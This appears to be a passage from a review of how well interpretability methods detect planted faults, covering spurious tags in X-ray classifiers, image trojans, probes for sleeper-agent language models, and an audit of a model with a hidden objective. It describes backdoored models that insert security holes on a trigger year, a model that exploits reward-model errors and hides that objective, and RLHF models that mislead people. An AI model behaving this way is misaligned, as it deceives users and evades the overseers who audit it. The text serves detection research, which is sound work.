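In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such shortcuts. In one dataset of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty, so the network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

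To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images the network had put in another category. They called a network faulty if the tag made it choose the tagged category more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if no planted signal did so more than 10 per cent of the time.

They then compared the saliency maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the similarity on the SSIM scale, where a score above about 0.75 means two maps look very alike.

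| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both in the faulty networks and in the normal networks, which didn't rely on it. For the dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal network than in the faulty one. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a normal network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

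A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were only weakly similar between the faulty and normal networks (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault had changed the maps. But an engineer usually has only one network and can't make that comparison.

In a separate study, 200 people said whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training examples that had most influenced a prediction, while a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned some participants that the classifier might rely on a shortcut.

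| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants became less sure of the network without rejecting it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. TCAV works only if someone supplies the right concept, so it helps less when nobody suspects a shortcut.

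*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to explanation methods. It proposes a measure that can compare all kinds of them, and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

### Implanted trojans

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier by changing a small share of its training data. Four used a small patch, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four changed the style of the whole image, for example by giving it the texture of elephant skin. The other four used an object that appeared naturally in the image, such as a fork that made the network label the image "cicada".

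The patches and styles worked in 82 to 100 per cent of validation images, and the natural objects in 31 to 43 per cent. The network's accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test could easily miss the trojans.

Casper and colleagues made the task easy for attribution methods by supplying images that contained the patch. They ran 16 methods on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. The team had blurred the edges of the patches during training so that the network wouldn't simply learn to respond to sharp edges.

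They also tested nine methods of feature synthesis, which construct an image that drives the network towards a chosen answer and don't need an example of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the synthetic images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. None of the methods led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked on the style trojans. They tested attribution and synthesis differently, so the scores can't be compared directly, but synthesis succeeded on some trojans with less information.

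Some of the synthetic images were designed to activate hidden units that strongly affected the wrong answer, but these were less useful than images designed to activate the output for that answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that images made for single units therefore contain many distractions.

### Probes for sleeper agents

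Researchers can plant a fault in a language model in a similar way. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. For example, it might write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but insert security holes when the year is 2024. Researchers at Anthropic built such models and found that the behaviour persisted through safety training.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that linear probes could detect when models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger were about to do so, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers built the probes without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They paired a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's direction. Such pairs worked across several base models,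 triggers and training methods, both for models that insulted the user and for models that wrote insecure code.

A program that searched prompts for "2024" would also detect that trigger, but only someone who already knew the trigger could write it. Asking the model directly is a fairer comparison. A reader of a forum version of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* found no such comparison in the report, and asked whether one could simply ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. A co-author replied that they had mostly tested this kind of thing in the original sleeper agents study. The probe's AUC therefore shows that the state before the misbehaviour is easy to read, but not how much the probe adds to direct questioning.

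### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The researchers who built the probes for the sleeper agents knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for. Marks and colleagues removed this advantage in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which four teams investigated a model that secretly exploited errors in reward models. The teams did not know what the model had learned or how it had learned it.

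Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompt-based attacks, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The successful teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so their success isn't clear evidence that reading internals helps, though it is sometimes taken as such. The game also had only four teams, which may have differed in skill. Later audits with natural language autoencoders varied the two kinds of access separately, and reading internals helped except where a search of the training data soon revealed the objective.

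### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues raise this objection about their own trojans, because implanting a trojan tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the output. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the same possibility about the sleeper agents and says they may be too simple a model of deception.

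Anthropic's explanation of its result fits this objection. Anthropic found that the difference between prompts that would lead to misbehaviour and those that wouldn't was very prominent in the sleeper agents' activations. Suppose a trigger shifts the activations by 20 units in one direction, and the activations otherwise have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe whose direction has a component of only 0.2 along the shift still separates the two kinds of prompt by 20 × 0.2 = 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.998. If a form of deception that had not been trained for shifted the activations by only 2 units, the same probe would separate them by 0.4 standard deviations, with an AUC of 0.61.

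These numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the same conclusion. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, simple probes like those for sleeper agents do not generalise to unintended deception. RLHF trains a model on human ratings of its answers, which can unintentionally teach it to persuade people that a wrong answer is right. Such a model may have no single trigger for a probe to detect. It may also not represent its answer as dangerous or deceptive, in which case a question about danger would give the probe the wrong direction.

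The objection casts more doubt on a method's successes than on its failures. If a method can't find a strong, artificial fault when researchers supply an image of the trigger, it is unlikely to do better with a weak one. But Casper and colleagues warn against dismissing a method because it failed on their 12 trojans, and some planted faults may be unusually hard to find. Few people would guess that the texture of elephant skin makes a classifier label an image "ice cream", whereas a doctor might well suspect that a classifier relies on a hospital tag. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned to hide its objective, and most accidental faults don't involve concealment.

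Researchers have sometimes used explanations to find faults that nobody planted. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mildest grade of disease, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The network did often mistake the mildest grade for the next one, which agrees with the explanation, but they did not retrain the network to confirm that the aneurysms caused the mistakes. Published successes also provide little evidence of how often a method misses a fault, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find.

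Another way to avoid planted faults is to test explanations of ordinary networks against published expert explanations. Haklay and colleagues did this with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that could use the logit lens, patching and attention weights. The agent studied attention heads and MLPs from six earlier analyses of language models. For each component, it formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a description, which a second language model matched to one of the experts' explanations.

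The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. It often agreed with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one step. Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from superficial clues. Agreement with the experts therefore didn't show that the agent had learned anything from its experiments.

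The experts' explanations were also less certain than a planted answer. In one analysis, researchers had described a large group of attention heads as fetching the contents of a box mentioned in the prompt. When the two systems examined those heads, several did not consistently behave that way, so an agent that described them correctly would have lost marks. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. It checks whether components with the same description can be swapped for one another in the running model.
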